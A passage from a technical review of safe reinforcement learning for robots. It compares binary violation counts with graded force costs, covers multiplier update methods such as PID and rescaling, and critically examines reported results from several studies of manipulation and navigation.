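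With a force cost, the method still depends on the unit of force. If the costs were multiplied by $a$, keeping the same behaviour would require dividing $\beta$ by $a^2$ and the maximum multiplier by $a$. Yu and colleagues also prove that an error in either average changes the multiplier in proportion to $\beta$. A small $\beta$ therefore limits the effect of a noisy batch, but it also weakens the response to a real violation. Severe impacts count fully in $c$ but have almost no influence on $m$. With a multiplier of 0.1 and $\tau=1$, 200 N of excess force reduces an episode's weight by a factor of about 500 million. The running tasks count steps above a speed limit, so they do not test how the method handles rare, large costs.

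### Damping the multiplier with PID control

The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past overruns. After a long period over budget, the total peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down. The penalty fades only after many batches under budget, and the cost may then rise again.

Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, one part of the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers that engineers use to hold a machine at a set temperature or speed. They added the other two parts. With $J_k$ the average cost in batch $k$, and $I_k$ the running total of $J_k-d$, never allowed below zero, the multiplier is

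$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P(J_k-d)+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\,J_k-J_{k-1})\big)$$

The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds to the current overrun and vanishes when the cost returns to the budget. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, responds to a rising cost, even when the cost is below the budget. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

On a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, adding the proportional term damped the cost oscillations at limits from 50 to 200. A high integral gain alone also removed them, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and reduced the reward. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting its limit.

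In exchange, the designer must set three gains and divide each by $a^2$ when the cost is multiplied by $a$. The faster proportional and derivative terms also pass on more noise. The derivative term compares two batches, so its error is about 1.4 times that of one batch. In the example with $p=0.01$ and a constant true cost, this error is 1.4 times the average cost for the binary version and 3.2 times for the graded one. Because the derivative term ignores decreases in cost, its noise adds a penalty on average. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms to handle noisy estimates, which brings back some of the delay.

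Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. Spoor and colleagues compared it with the ordinary update on eight tasks, with two limits each, and found no consistent winner. With a limit of 10 on a navigation task, PID ended at a cost of 27.5 and the ordinary update at 9.1. With a limit of 25 on the running Ant, PID ended at 18.6 and the ordinary update at 27.8. They tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term and an integral gain of 0.0001, so the low gain may explain PID's failure on the navigation task. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the two methods, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID still reacts late and depends too much on its settings. Their replacement, based on another industrial control method, reduced violations by up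 to 74%.

### Rescaling and clipping the cost

The simplest way to keep the choice of force unit from affecting training is to divide the force and the budget by a fixed reference, such as the 50 N threshold. This has no drawback, although someone still has to tune the step size. Dividing by the budget instead keeps the limit at 1, but it makes the penalty build up four times as fast whenever the designer halves the budget, and it fails for a budget of zero.

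*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) instead updates the logarithm of the multiplier. A gradient step then changes $\log\lambda$ by $\eta\lambda(J_c-d)$. Multiplying the cost and its limit by $a$ leaves this step unchanged if the starting multiplier is divided by $a$. However, a multiplier near zero changes very slowly, even when the violation is large. Bohez and colleagues avoid a slow start by setting the multiplier to its maximum value at the beginning of training. They also keep the combined critic values bounded, because a large multiplier can inflate them and destabilise learning.

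Clipping the costs can reduce their relative noise, which rescaling cannot do. In the example where one violation in ten is 300 N over the threshold and the others are 15 N over, a ceiling of 100 N lowers the CV from 2 to 1.1 and the relative error from 2.2 to 1.5. However, a 300 N excess then counts the same as a 100 N excess. Clipping also makes the budget understate the true excess force. The average clipped cost of a violation is 23.5 N, while the true average is 43.5 N, so a policy that just meets the clipped budget produces almost twice as much excess force as the budget allows. The designer can avoid this second problem by clipping only the costs that train the critic and the policy, and updating the multiplier from the unclipped forces. The budget then limits the true average again, but the multiplier updates are as noisy as they were without clipping.

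## Do denser costs produce safer policies?

Rescaling and clipping change the costs that a robot has already recorded, while a denser cost adds nonzero values on steps without a violation. In several reported experiments, there were fewer violations with a denser cost, but many of these costs also made the constraint stricter, so it is hard to tell whether the density or the stricter constraint helped.

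### Violations under a zero budget

He et al. trained Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian version of PPO on Safety Gym navigation tasks. With a cost budget of 0.5 per episode, both algorithms brought the average cost down to about 0.5. Both still produced violations after training converged when the budget was 0.

The first experiments used negative budgets, which no policy can meet because costs are never below zero. CPO eliminated nearly all violations with a budget of −0.1 and all of them with −1, but its reward dropped sharply. When CPO is over budget in this way, its updates only reduce cost and ignore reward. For PPO-Lagrangian, a negative budget worked no better than zero. A larger multiplier magnifies the recorded costs but adds no information about the steps before them.

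They then replaced the cost with one for approaching an obstacle. With $\ell_t$ the distance to the nearest obstacle at step $t$, it is

$$c_t=\max(0,\ \ell_{t-1}-\ell_t)$$

A robot that moves from 2 m to 0.5 m from an obstacle accumulates a cost of 1.5, whether or not it hits anything. Moving away adds no cost. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a good reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly but lost much of its reward, probably because almost any useful route brings the robot closer to some obstacle and so exceeds a cost budget of zero.

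Without the maximum in this formula, the cost is negative when the robot moves away from an obstacle, and the undiscounted total is $\ell_0-\ell_T$, the starting distance minus the final one. A robot could drive through a hazard and still have a total cost of zero if it ended as far from an obstacle as it started. Neither algorithm eliminated violations with this version.

Another version was binary, with a cost of 1 for every step that brought the robot closer. It made CPO safe and PPO-Lagrangian nearly safe, but both lost most of their reward. (As written, the formula also charges 1 when the distance stays the same, so even a parked robot would accumulate cost.)

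This last version allows a rare comparison between a binary and a graded cost with almost the same trigger. PPO-Lagrangian kept a good reward with the graded cost but not with the binary one. However, the costs also differ in scale. A robot that approaches by 1 m over 100 steps accumulates a cost of 1 under the graded formula and 100 under the binary one. When costs are 100 times larger, a Lagrangian method with a fixed step size builds up the penalty 10,000 times as fast. The difference in scale, rather than the binary form, may therefore explain the lost reward.

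### An evolved cost

He and colleagues next automated the design of the cost with an evolutionary search, which they call AutoCost.

1. Start with 50 random neural networks. Each has 41 parameters and turns eight readings from the robot's obstacle sensor into a cost between 0 and 1.
2. Add each network's cost to the original cost, then train both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the sum with a budget of 0.
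3. Keep the 10% of networks that led to the fewest real violations. If more than 10% led to none, keep those with the highest reward.
4. Create the next generation by adding noise to the parameters of these networks or rescaling them, and return to step 2.

None of the first 50 networks led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run.

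He and colleagues searched on one task, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazard zones. They then tested the best network on other tasks without changing it. It eliminated violations for both algorithms when the robot had to push a box, when solid pillars replaced the zones, and when a car replaced the simple robot. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO failed to learn the task with or without the added cost. The paper reports these results as training curves, which show the following outcomes for the simple robot:

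| Cost, with a budget of 0 | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Distance moved closer | No violations, much lower reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Signed change in distance | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| 1 for each step closer | No violations, very low reward | Almost no violations, very low reward |
| Hand-made cost with a 3× safety margin | No violations, less reward than the evolved cost | No violations, less reward than the evolved cost |
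| Original plus evolved cost | No violations, somewhat lower reward | No violations, somewhat lower reward |

A map of the evolved cost shows high values in a band around each hazard, so the cost acts as a safety margin. The hand-made margin also eliminated violations, which suggests that the margin accounts for the safety and that the search mainly recovered some of the reward. That would fit the selection rule, which favours high reward once enough networks reach zero violations.

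The added cost also keeps the algorithm permanently over budget. The network's output passes through a sigmoid, which is always above zero, so no policy can bring the total to 0. He and colleagues confirm that the combined cost stayed above its budget even after real violations had stopped. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier would then keep rising, and the balance between safety and reward would depend partly on when training stopped. A small positive budget on the combined cost would avoid this, but the designer would have to find the right value by trial and error.

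The experiment is weaker evidence against binary costs than it first appears. He and colleagues introduce it as a response to indicator costs, but their appendix defines the original hazard cost as $\max(0, R-\ell)$, where $R$ is the zone's radius and $\ell$ is the distance from its centre. This cost is already graded by depth. Only the pillars have a cost of 0 or 1. Both algorithms failed to reach zero violations with either kind of obstacle, so grading the cost inside the zone was not enough. The improvement came from extending the cost beyond the edge.

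### Margins when the data contain no violations

A margin can help even if the cost stays binary. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on recordings in which almost nothing goes wrong. These recordings often end just before a collision because a person stopped the robot. The last state looks safe in the data, although the robot was moving too fast to avoid the obstacle on its own.

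Their method gives a language model a description of the safety rule and asks it to write a cost function that is stricter than the rule. The function must flag every known unsafe example, of which there may be up to 100, and the share of safe data that it flags must fall within a chosen range. If it fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again. A learned model of the robot's motion then simulates what could happen from the recorded states, and the method keeps the simulated episodes that reach a flagged state.

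The margin helps here because errors in the motion model build up with every simulated step. If the flagged region starts earlier, the simulation needs fewer steps to show that a state leads to danger. Xue and colleagues report that safety performance improved by more than 400% on data without violations. This improvement comes from the whole method, including the simulated violations, so it does not measure the effect of the margin alone.

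*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* reports a more extreme failure without a margin. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a robot arm trained without the study's proximity term ended up colliding in every episode. Sparsity may not be the only cause. In the final reward, a collision subtracts 0.2, and each time step subtracts 0.05 plus the distance to the goal. If the preliminary runs used similar weights, crashing early could have lost less reward than continuing. The study avoided the problem by letting episodes continue after a collision.

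### Spreading one violation over earlier steps

A margin changes which behaviour the constraint allows. Redistribution-based Cost Inference, the method that gives each step the change in an episode's predicted cost, keeps the constraint the same and changes only when the cost arrives. Gelo and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let $C(\tau)$ be the original cost of an episode $\tau$, either 0 or 1, and let $\tilde c_t$ be the redistributed costs. If $\sum_t\tilde c_t=C(\tau)$ for every episode, then for every policy $\pi$ and every multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$,

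$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]-d\Big)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]-d\big)$$

The ideal multiplier therefore stays the same, as well as the best policy.

The theorem does not require accurate predictions, because the method adds any missing cost to the last step. If the prediction network always output 0, the whole cost would be assigned to the last step, as before. The guarantee would still hold, but the learner would gain nothing. Any practical benefit comes from the cost critic, which is easier to train if costs rise gradually as danger approaches than if they are zero until the final step.

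The equality fails when costs are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving half of a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises the discounted total from 0.37 to 0.49, so the same budget becomes stricter. The critic may also lack information, because the redistributed cost depends on the whole episode so far, while an ordinary critic receives only the current state and action. If two histories lead to the same state but different costs, the critic can learn only their average.

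Gelo and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and on a simulated robot arm that had to reach targets without entering a spherical zone. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes, mostly from policies trained to ignore safety, and cut each one off at its first violation. They then trained policies with the same offline learning algorithm under four conditions: no safety cost, the single terminal cost, a cost from a classifier trained to recognise danger, and the redistributed cost. For each condition they tried several budgets, chose the policy with the fewest violations, and tested it on 1,000 new episodes.

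Redistribution gave the lowest violation rates on both tasks. Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction but do not name the baseline. On the highway, the reward did not differ significantly from that of training without a safety cost ($p=0.35$), although a moderate loss could easily go undetected with only a few training runs. The advantage persisted despite label errors, such as stop points up to 15 steps early or late and wrong labels on 20% of episodes.

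This is the best evidence among these experiments that density itself helps, because the redistributed cost and the terminal cost define the same constraint. Still, the method finds steps that tend to come before violations, which may not be the steps that cause them. It also cannot recover severity, because the redistributed costs add up to 1 whether an arm's violation is a 60 N press or a 250 N blow. Gelo and colleagues leave graded feedback to future work.

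### Learning from verdicts on whole episodes

Sometimes the only information is a person's verdict on whether an episode was acceptable, with no indication of when it went wrong. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) estimates each step's contribution from such verdicts. It assumes that once an episode becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. Its examples of such violations are crashing and exceeding a total safety budget.

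The method predicts the probability that an episode is still acceptable at step $T$ as a product of factors, one for each step:

$$\hat P_T=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\hat p_t,\qquad 0\le\hat p_t\le 1$$

A factor near 1 means the step added little evidence of a violation. Taking $-\log\hat p_t$ turns each factor into a cost. For example, if the factors are 0.99, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.98, the episode has a 28% chance of being acceptable, and the costs are 0.01, 0.05, 1.20 and 0.02, with nearly all of the total at the third step. The network learns these factors by matching their product to the verdicts. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps choose the episodes a person should label next.

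Low and colleagues require at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable. By Jensen's inequality, limiting the expected total of the logarithmic costs to $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, is enough to ensure this if the predictions are accurate. But this limit is stricter than necessary. An episode with a 1% chance of being acceptable has a total cost of 4.6, so the limit would allow only about one such episode in 44, while the 90% requirement itself would allow about one in ten.

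Low and colleagues tested the method by hiding a simulator's binary cost and labelling episodes unacceptable when their total cost exceeded 25. The table shows results from an earlier version of the paper alongside those for PPO-Lagrangian, which had full access to the cost and the budget.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: true cost | TraCeS: reward | TraCeS: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
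| Ant | 3,313 | 14.4 | 2,885 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,373 | 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 29.1 | 1,611 | 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 10.3 | 2,211 | 24.1 |

The learned cost kept the average cost within budget for every robot, even though the algorithm never saw the real cost. Learning it required about 2,700 to 5,700 labelled episodes per robot, in addition to earlier training on recorded data. But for three of the four robots, the original binary cost led to fewer violations and more reward. *TraCeS* is therefore a good substitute when no cost is available, but these results don't justify replacing a binary cost that the simulator already provides.

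The learned costs also peaked around the moment when the running total of violations passed 25. This is correct given the labels, under which 24 violations are acceptable and 26 are not, but it does not mean that the last violation was more dangerous than the first.

### Danger scores from camera images

A camera may show danger before a simulator records any cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, a paper from June, averaged CLIP's crash scores for the views from a simulated car and added the result, $\bar v$, to the multiplier update:

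$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_1(\hat J_c-d)+\eta_2(\bar v-\tau)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a reference level for the score, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes. The multiplier was meant to rise when danger was visible, without waiting for collisions. A second CLIP score, for views that looked safe, added a small bonus to the reward. The paper illustrated the early warning with one episode, in which the danger score rose several steps before the cost.

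Tetteh and Fleming's more careful study in September found that the CLIP score did not rise before collisions. They ran 96 tests on 360 racetrack episodes, and in every test the score was higher shortly before contact than at other times in fewer than half of the comparisons.

Averaging the scores over many episodes discards their order, so even with a perfect danger detector, the multiplier update could not reflect when the danger appeared. The added term also shifted the budget of 25 by only about 0.001, given $\eta_2=0.01$, a reference level of 0.5 and an average score of 0.624. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the training records without the term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.0004 in any run.

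Both papers nevertheless found fewer catastrophes in one setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They define a catastrophe as an episode with a total cost above 100, four times the budget, so the word refers to accumulated cost, not the force of a crash.

| MetaDrive setting | June: without CLIP | June: with CLIP | September: without CLIP | September: with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
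| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The benefit appeared in the medium setting in June but in the hard setting in September, so a general effect is doubtful. In September, two sets of training runs with the same configuration differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, which is large compared with the 12-point improvement. Some of that improvement may also come from cars doing less. In the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and little reward with CLIP, compared with 5.2% without it. According to the September study, the simulator maps the June test scenario numbers back into the training set, although the June paper describes those scenarios as new to the policies.

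Neither main method made the safety cost denser, since the simulator's collision cost stayed the same. The multiplier term had almost no effect, so any real improvement probably came from the reward bonus. The June paper did test adding the danger score directly to the cost. For CPO on the racetrack, this led to catastrophes in 20% of episodes, compared with 13% without CLIP.

### Contact probabilities from a world model

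*SafeDojo* (2026) gives a vision-language-action model a dense cost based on learned predictions of contact. The robot's policy trains inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action. A second network takes the current scene and the next eight planned actions and estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. It was trained on 1,500 simulated episodes, half of them with collisions. On new data, it scored a contact step higher than a safe step 91% to 97% of the time.

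The cost of each imagined episode is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. With perfect predictions, the cost would increase with the duration of contact only up to 16 steps. A one-step contact would have a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06, and contacts of 20 and 100 steps would both have a cost of 1. If episodes A, B and C from the earlier example were contacts with an obstacle, the 250 N blow (B) would have by far the lowest cost, well within the budget, while the press and the light lean would have equal costs.

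On simulated table-top tasks with obstacles near the target, the *SafeDojo* policy completed 53.25% of episodes without a collision. SafeVLA, a constrained method without a world model, completed 45%, and a world-model method without a safety cost completed 44.88%. When the obstacles were further away, in positions that did not appear in training, *SafeDojo* and SafeVLA were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.5%. On a real robot, *SafeDojo* safely completed an average of 70% of trials across five tasks, the highest average of the methods tested.

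These comparisons change several things at once, including the source of the training episodes and the reward signal. A test on a single task isolates the cost better, and there removing the contact predictor lowered safe success from 48% to 38%. This shows that having a safety cost helps, but not that a dense cost is better than a sparse one, because the test compared the predictor with no cost at all. The starting value of the multiplier had a larger effect on the same task, with safe success of 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

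### The missing test of force

*SafeDojo* trained its contact predictor on binary labels and acknowledges that these do not capture contact force. The costs in the other experiments do not measure force either. They vary with distance, time or the probability of a violation, so the experiments test whether more frequent signals help, but not whether a robot learns to hit things less hard when harder hits cost more.

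No published experiment appears to have trained the same algorithm on a contact task with a 0-or-1 cost and again with a cost scaled by force; searches of arXiv found none. Such a test would need to use the same force threshold for both costs and divide the force cost by that threshold, so that the choice of unit did not affect the result. Because the same budget would set a different limit under each cost, the test would also have to compare policies that earn the same reward, and record their peak forces as well as their violations.

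## What have robots trained on each kind of cost achieved?

Without a direct comparison, the evidence about contact comes from separate robots, each trained on one kind of cost, and there is little evidence for either kind. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, found limited evidence for safety trained into the policy itself.

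The two groups of robots also differ in how they were trained. The main binary result comes from a Lagrangian method with a budget. The graded results mostly come from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, with no budget or multiplier. They show what a robot can learn when harder contacts are penalized more, but they do not test a Lagrangian method on a graded cost.

### A household robot trained on violation counts

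*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model for a simulated robot that moves around homes and picks things up. The homes contain five kinds of hazard: tight corners, blind spots (obstacles the robot has seen but can no longer see), fragile items crowded together, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

Every violation has a cost of 1. For corners and dangerous equipment, each step that breaks the rule incurs that cost. The other three rules cover sequences of several steps, and only the last step incurs the cost. A blind-spot violation, for instance, occurs when the robot sees an obstacle, loses sight of it and then hits it. An accident among fragile items that unfolds over ten steps therefore has a cost of 1, while bumping into a corner for ten steps has a total cost of 10.

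The training update adds up the five costs and applies one multiplier to the sum. The multiplier starts at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, as in SafePO's example code. These values suit a count better than a sum of newtons. The budget is 20% of the level at which cost plateaued under FLaRe, a fine-tuning method that optimizes only for task success. A second baseline, FLaRe-RS, subtracts the safety costs from FLaRe's reward as a fixed penalty.

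| Task | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | FLaRe-RS: success | FLaRe-RS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% | 1.854 | 82.2% | 12.356 | 75.0% | 4.755 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% | 0.372 | 91.2% | 7.076 | 91.8% | 7.496 |
| Find and fetch | 63.7% | 8.084 | 60.5% | 43.364 | 45.0% | 18.190 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell from 62.8 with FLaRe to 10.3 with SafeVLA, which matches the 83.58% reduction that Zhang and colleagues report. Most of the cost in both totals came from the fetching task. Averaging the three tasks' percentage reductions would give 87%. Average success rose from 78% with FLaRe to 81% with SafeVLA.

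The size of the reduction largely reflects the budget, since a limit of 20% of FLaRe's cost requires an 80% cut. On object navigation, the budget was about 2.3 and SafeVLA's cost was 1.854. More interestingly, a large pretrained policy met the budget without a drop in success rate. Tighter budgets gave lower costs, although a limit of 10% may have reduced the success rate slightly.

Fixed penalties did worse than an adjustable multiplier. FLaRe-RS, which uses a fixed penalty, had a higher cost than FLaRe when picking things up and lost a quarter of its successes when fetching. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed weights, and none that met the budget succeeded as often as the adjustable multiplier. This agrees with Roy and colleagues' search over penalty weights. Both studies compare ways of applying a binary cost.

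The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm, because the cost can record violations only if the scenes provoke them. Training with the same cost and method in simple one-room scenes without the hazards resulted in a cost of 5.01 and a success rate of 64.5% on object navigation.

### Does a lower count mean milder accidents?

Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that the upper bound on the severity of unsafe behaviour fell to 1/35 of FLaRe's. Their evidence is the distribution of total cost per episode, in which no SafeVLA episode exceeded 10. (This probably describes object navigation alone, because an average of 8.084 on the fetching task would leave little room below a maximum of 10.)

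The total cost counts violations, so a worst episode with 1/35 of the cost has 1/35 as many violations, each of which could be of any force. The distribution does show that SafeVLA no longer has episodes in which the robot collides repeatedly.

In a test with impossible tasks, FLaRe averaged a cost of 71.68, much of it from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA averaged 2.20. The SafeVLA robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop moving. Stopping keeps the cost count low, no matter how hard the earlier contacts were.

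The average cost of each hazard is more revealing than the total:

| Hazard | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile items | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Precarious objects | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots make up 96% of FLaRe's cost and 97% of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every category, but violations involving dangerous equipment rose from FLaRe's 0.020 per episode to 0.065. That is still below the 0.218 of the model from which both methods started, and the numbers are small enough that the rise could be chance. But the training gave the robot little incentive to avoid these violations, because touching a lit stove added no more cost than bumping into a corner and happened far less often. A separate budget for dangerous equipment would address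 this without grading.

The best sign of milder outcomes is a count of fallen objects. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new safety rules from the robots' unsafe behaviour, then counted how often the trained policies broke them. Policies trained with FLaRe knocked down 0.679 objects per episode, compared with 0.185 for SafeVLA. This count records consequences but not their severity, since a plastic cup counts the same as a vase. About 97% of these events also broke one of the original five rules, so the training had already penalized most of them.

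In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues explain that they chose binary costs for clarity and left severity weights to future work. They argue that severity depends on context, since breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. This is a good reason to avoid a universal severity scale, and a cost based on force would not capture that difference either. But the claim about severity remains unsupported.

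### A force penalty on a real robot

*FORGE* has the clearest published test of a graded cost, because its real-robot trials include policies trained without the force penalty. The policies learned in simulation to insert an 8 mm peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut. During training, the force threshold varied between 5 and 10 N and the policies received it as an input, so an operator can change the threshold without retraining.

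The penalty weight was 0.2 per newton of excess for the peg and 0.05 for the other two tasks. A step 5 N over the threshold therefore drew a penalty of 1 for the peg and 0.25 for the others. Placing the part and finishing each earned a bonus of 1.

Each row of the table gives the results of 45 real trials. The gain is the stiffness setting of the arm's controller, and a higher gain makes the arm push harder towards its commanded position.

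| Task | Force penalty | Gain | Success | Mean force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | Yes | 600 | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg | No | 600 | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
| Peg | No | 400 | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
| Gear | Yes | 600 | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear | No | 600 | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |
| Gear | No | 400 | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N |

At the same gain, the penalty roughly halved the mean force on the peg and lowered the average peak by 23%. On the gear, it lowered the mean by 16% and the peak by 4%, which is within the measurement error. There are no comparison figures for the nut because it always slipped out of the gripper without the penalty.

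Turning the gain down to 400 produced lower force peaks than the penalty did, but the robot then failed more often. The penalty's main benefit was therefore to let the robot use a stiffer controller and still succeed. Even with the penalty, the average peak was above 10 N, the highest threshold used in training. A penalty on the sum of excess force allows this because a brief peak adds little to the sum and may help the robot finish the task.

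A policy trained with the penalty but without force readings kept some of the benefit, inserting the peg in 82% of trials at a mean force of 7.1 N. The penalty had apparently trained the policy to move more gently, as well as to react to contact.

A snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to close was used to test whether the threshold given to the policy limited the robot's force. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt that it judged a failure. If the robot kept its force below the threshold, the buckle should close only on the third attempt, at 17.5 N. This happened in nine of ten runs, and in the other the buckle closed at a threshold of 12.5 N. The threshold therefore affected how much force the policy used, at least on this task.

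### Does the policy respond to its force limit?

A policy can satisfy a force limit without adjusting to it, by always being gentle. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* distinguishes this from adapting to the limit in simulation. A robot pushes a peg into a hole tilted by about 17°, with a limit between 6.5 and 9 N on the force along the hole. The policy receives the limit as an input and sets the robot's forward speed, its stiffness and the corrections to its aim.

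The main force penalty starts 10% below the limit $F_{\max}$ and grows with the square of the overrun:

$$100\times\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{F_j-0.9\,F_{\max}}{F_{\max}}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the force at physics step $j$, and $D = 2$ is the number of physics steps per policy step. A steady force at the limit gives a cost of 1, a force 20% above it gives 9, and a force at twice the limit gives 121. Unlike a plain sum of excess force, this cost penalizes one hard push more than several mild ones with the same total excess.

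To test how the policies respond to the force limit, the study froze them after training and changed only the limit. The action for the advance rate, which runs from −1 (slowest) to 1 (fastest), rose by an average of 0.282 for each extra newton allowed, and all five training runs showed the same trend. Without the limit as an input during training, the change was 0.000143 per newton, or practically zero. At the tightest limit of 6.5 N, the policy trained with the limit as an input completed 36.9% of insertions without exceeding it, compared with 3.1% for the policy trained without it. Both could still push the peg in, so the difference was due to the force they used.

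The force penalty may not be responsible for the whole response, because another part of the reward asks for it directly. During contact, the reward penalizes any departure from a target advance rate:

$$a^*=1-2\chi+0.75\,b,\qquad b=2\,\frac{F_{\max}-6.5}{9.0-6.5}-1$$

where $\chi$ is the share of the limit in use, and the result is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. If $\chi$ stays the same, the target rises by 0.6 for every newton added to the limit. The policy learned about half that slope. The experiment shows that the policy needs to see the limit in order to adapt to it, but it cannot show that a graded force penalty would be enough to teach the adaptation.

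Responding to the force limit made little difference to the score over the whole range of limits. The policy that received the limit as an input completed 85.8% of insertions within it, and the version without that input completed 82.4%. A third version received the permitted range of controller gains instead and completed 89.3% by being gentle throughout. The differences among these three policies were not statistically significant. A fixed controller completed 50.1%.

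The score is binary, so an insertion fails if the force exceeds the limit by any amount at any physics step. Reducing a large overrun to a small one, which the squared penalty encourages, therefore doesn't improve the score. Compliance also dropped outside the training conditions. With a limit of 5.5 N, none of the insertions complied, although most still reached full depth. With friction somewhat higher than in training, compliance fell to 14.9%.

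### Reflexes trained on virtual contacts

*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* builds on the excess-force penalty from *FORGE* but trains a reflex policy, which is a lower layer of the robot's control. A planner or another policy sends a desired hand position, and the reflex policy turns it into joint positions that yield when the arm meets resistance. It learned this from virtual contact with a spring, a flat surface and a rail. The policy has no force sensor and infers contact from the last half second of joint and hand movements.

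On a real arm, the study compared the reflex with a conventional controller that converts each commanded position into joint angles and tracks them. The task was to insert a peg into very tight holes, with a force threshold of 10 N. These are the results when the peg started directly above the hole, from 50 trials each:

| Tolerance | Controller | Success | Mean force | Highest force in any trial |
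|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | Reflex | 100% | 4.8 N | 20.7 N |
| 0.1 mm | Conventional | 96% | 8.9 N | 27.7 N |
| 0.02 mm | Reflex | 58% | 7.4 N | 34.0 N |
| 0.02 mm | Conventional | 22% | 18.9 N | 54.4 N |

As on *FORGE*'s peg task, the mean force fell by a larger percentage than the peak force. For the tighter hole, the mean fell by 61%, while the peak fell by 37% and was still over three times the threshold. When the peg started 5 mm off centre, the peak force with the reflex reached 40 N. Without the table's last column, a mean force below 10 N would look like compliance.

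Even those peaks may be underestimates. The study estimated forces from motor currents and removed spikes lasting only one or two readings. This is a reasonable way to filter out sensor noise, but it could also remove a real blow as brief as the one in episode B.

In two other tests, most or all of the reflex's force readings were below its threshold. When two arms squeezed a 1 kg box in simulation, the palm force stayed at or below 2 N, even when the command placed the hands 17.5 cm inside the box. On the real robot, the conventional controller became unstable at that depth. When the arm followed rough simulated surfaces, 95% of the reflex's force readings during contact were below 7.4 N, against a threshold of 10 N. That figure doesn't show how high the other 5% were.

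These results are hard to credit to the graded penalty, because the study did not train a reflex without it. The reflex was also rewarded for tracking a position it could reach without exceeding the threshold. In the insertion test, each controller worked under its own high-level policy based on *FORGE*'s design, so both probably had an excess-force penalty at that level. The comparison supports the reflex as a complete system, but *FORGE*'s own trials are better evidence about the penalty.

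### When measures of force disagree

In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four policies on the same contact task, and the ranking depended on the measure. In the simulated task, a robot arm has to touch four regions of a rubber ring with a probe while keeping the force at or below 60 N. ACT, a policy that predicts a long sequence of movements at once, learned the task by imitating 800 demonstrations. PAC-ACT is the same policy after further reinforcement learning with a force penalty in the reward. The other two are Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, and π0.5, a large vision-language-action model. Each policy ran for 50 episodes of 300 steps.

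| Measure | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | PAC-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean force | 38.7 N | 12.3 N | 33.0 N | 3.9 N |
| Standard deviation of force | 94.1 N | 60.2 N | 221.8 N | 4.3 N |
| Readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Maximum force | 8,452.5 N | 3,144.6 N | 7,349.0 N | 120.9 N |
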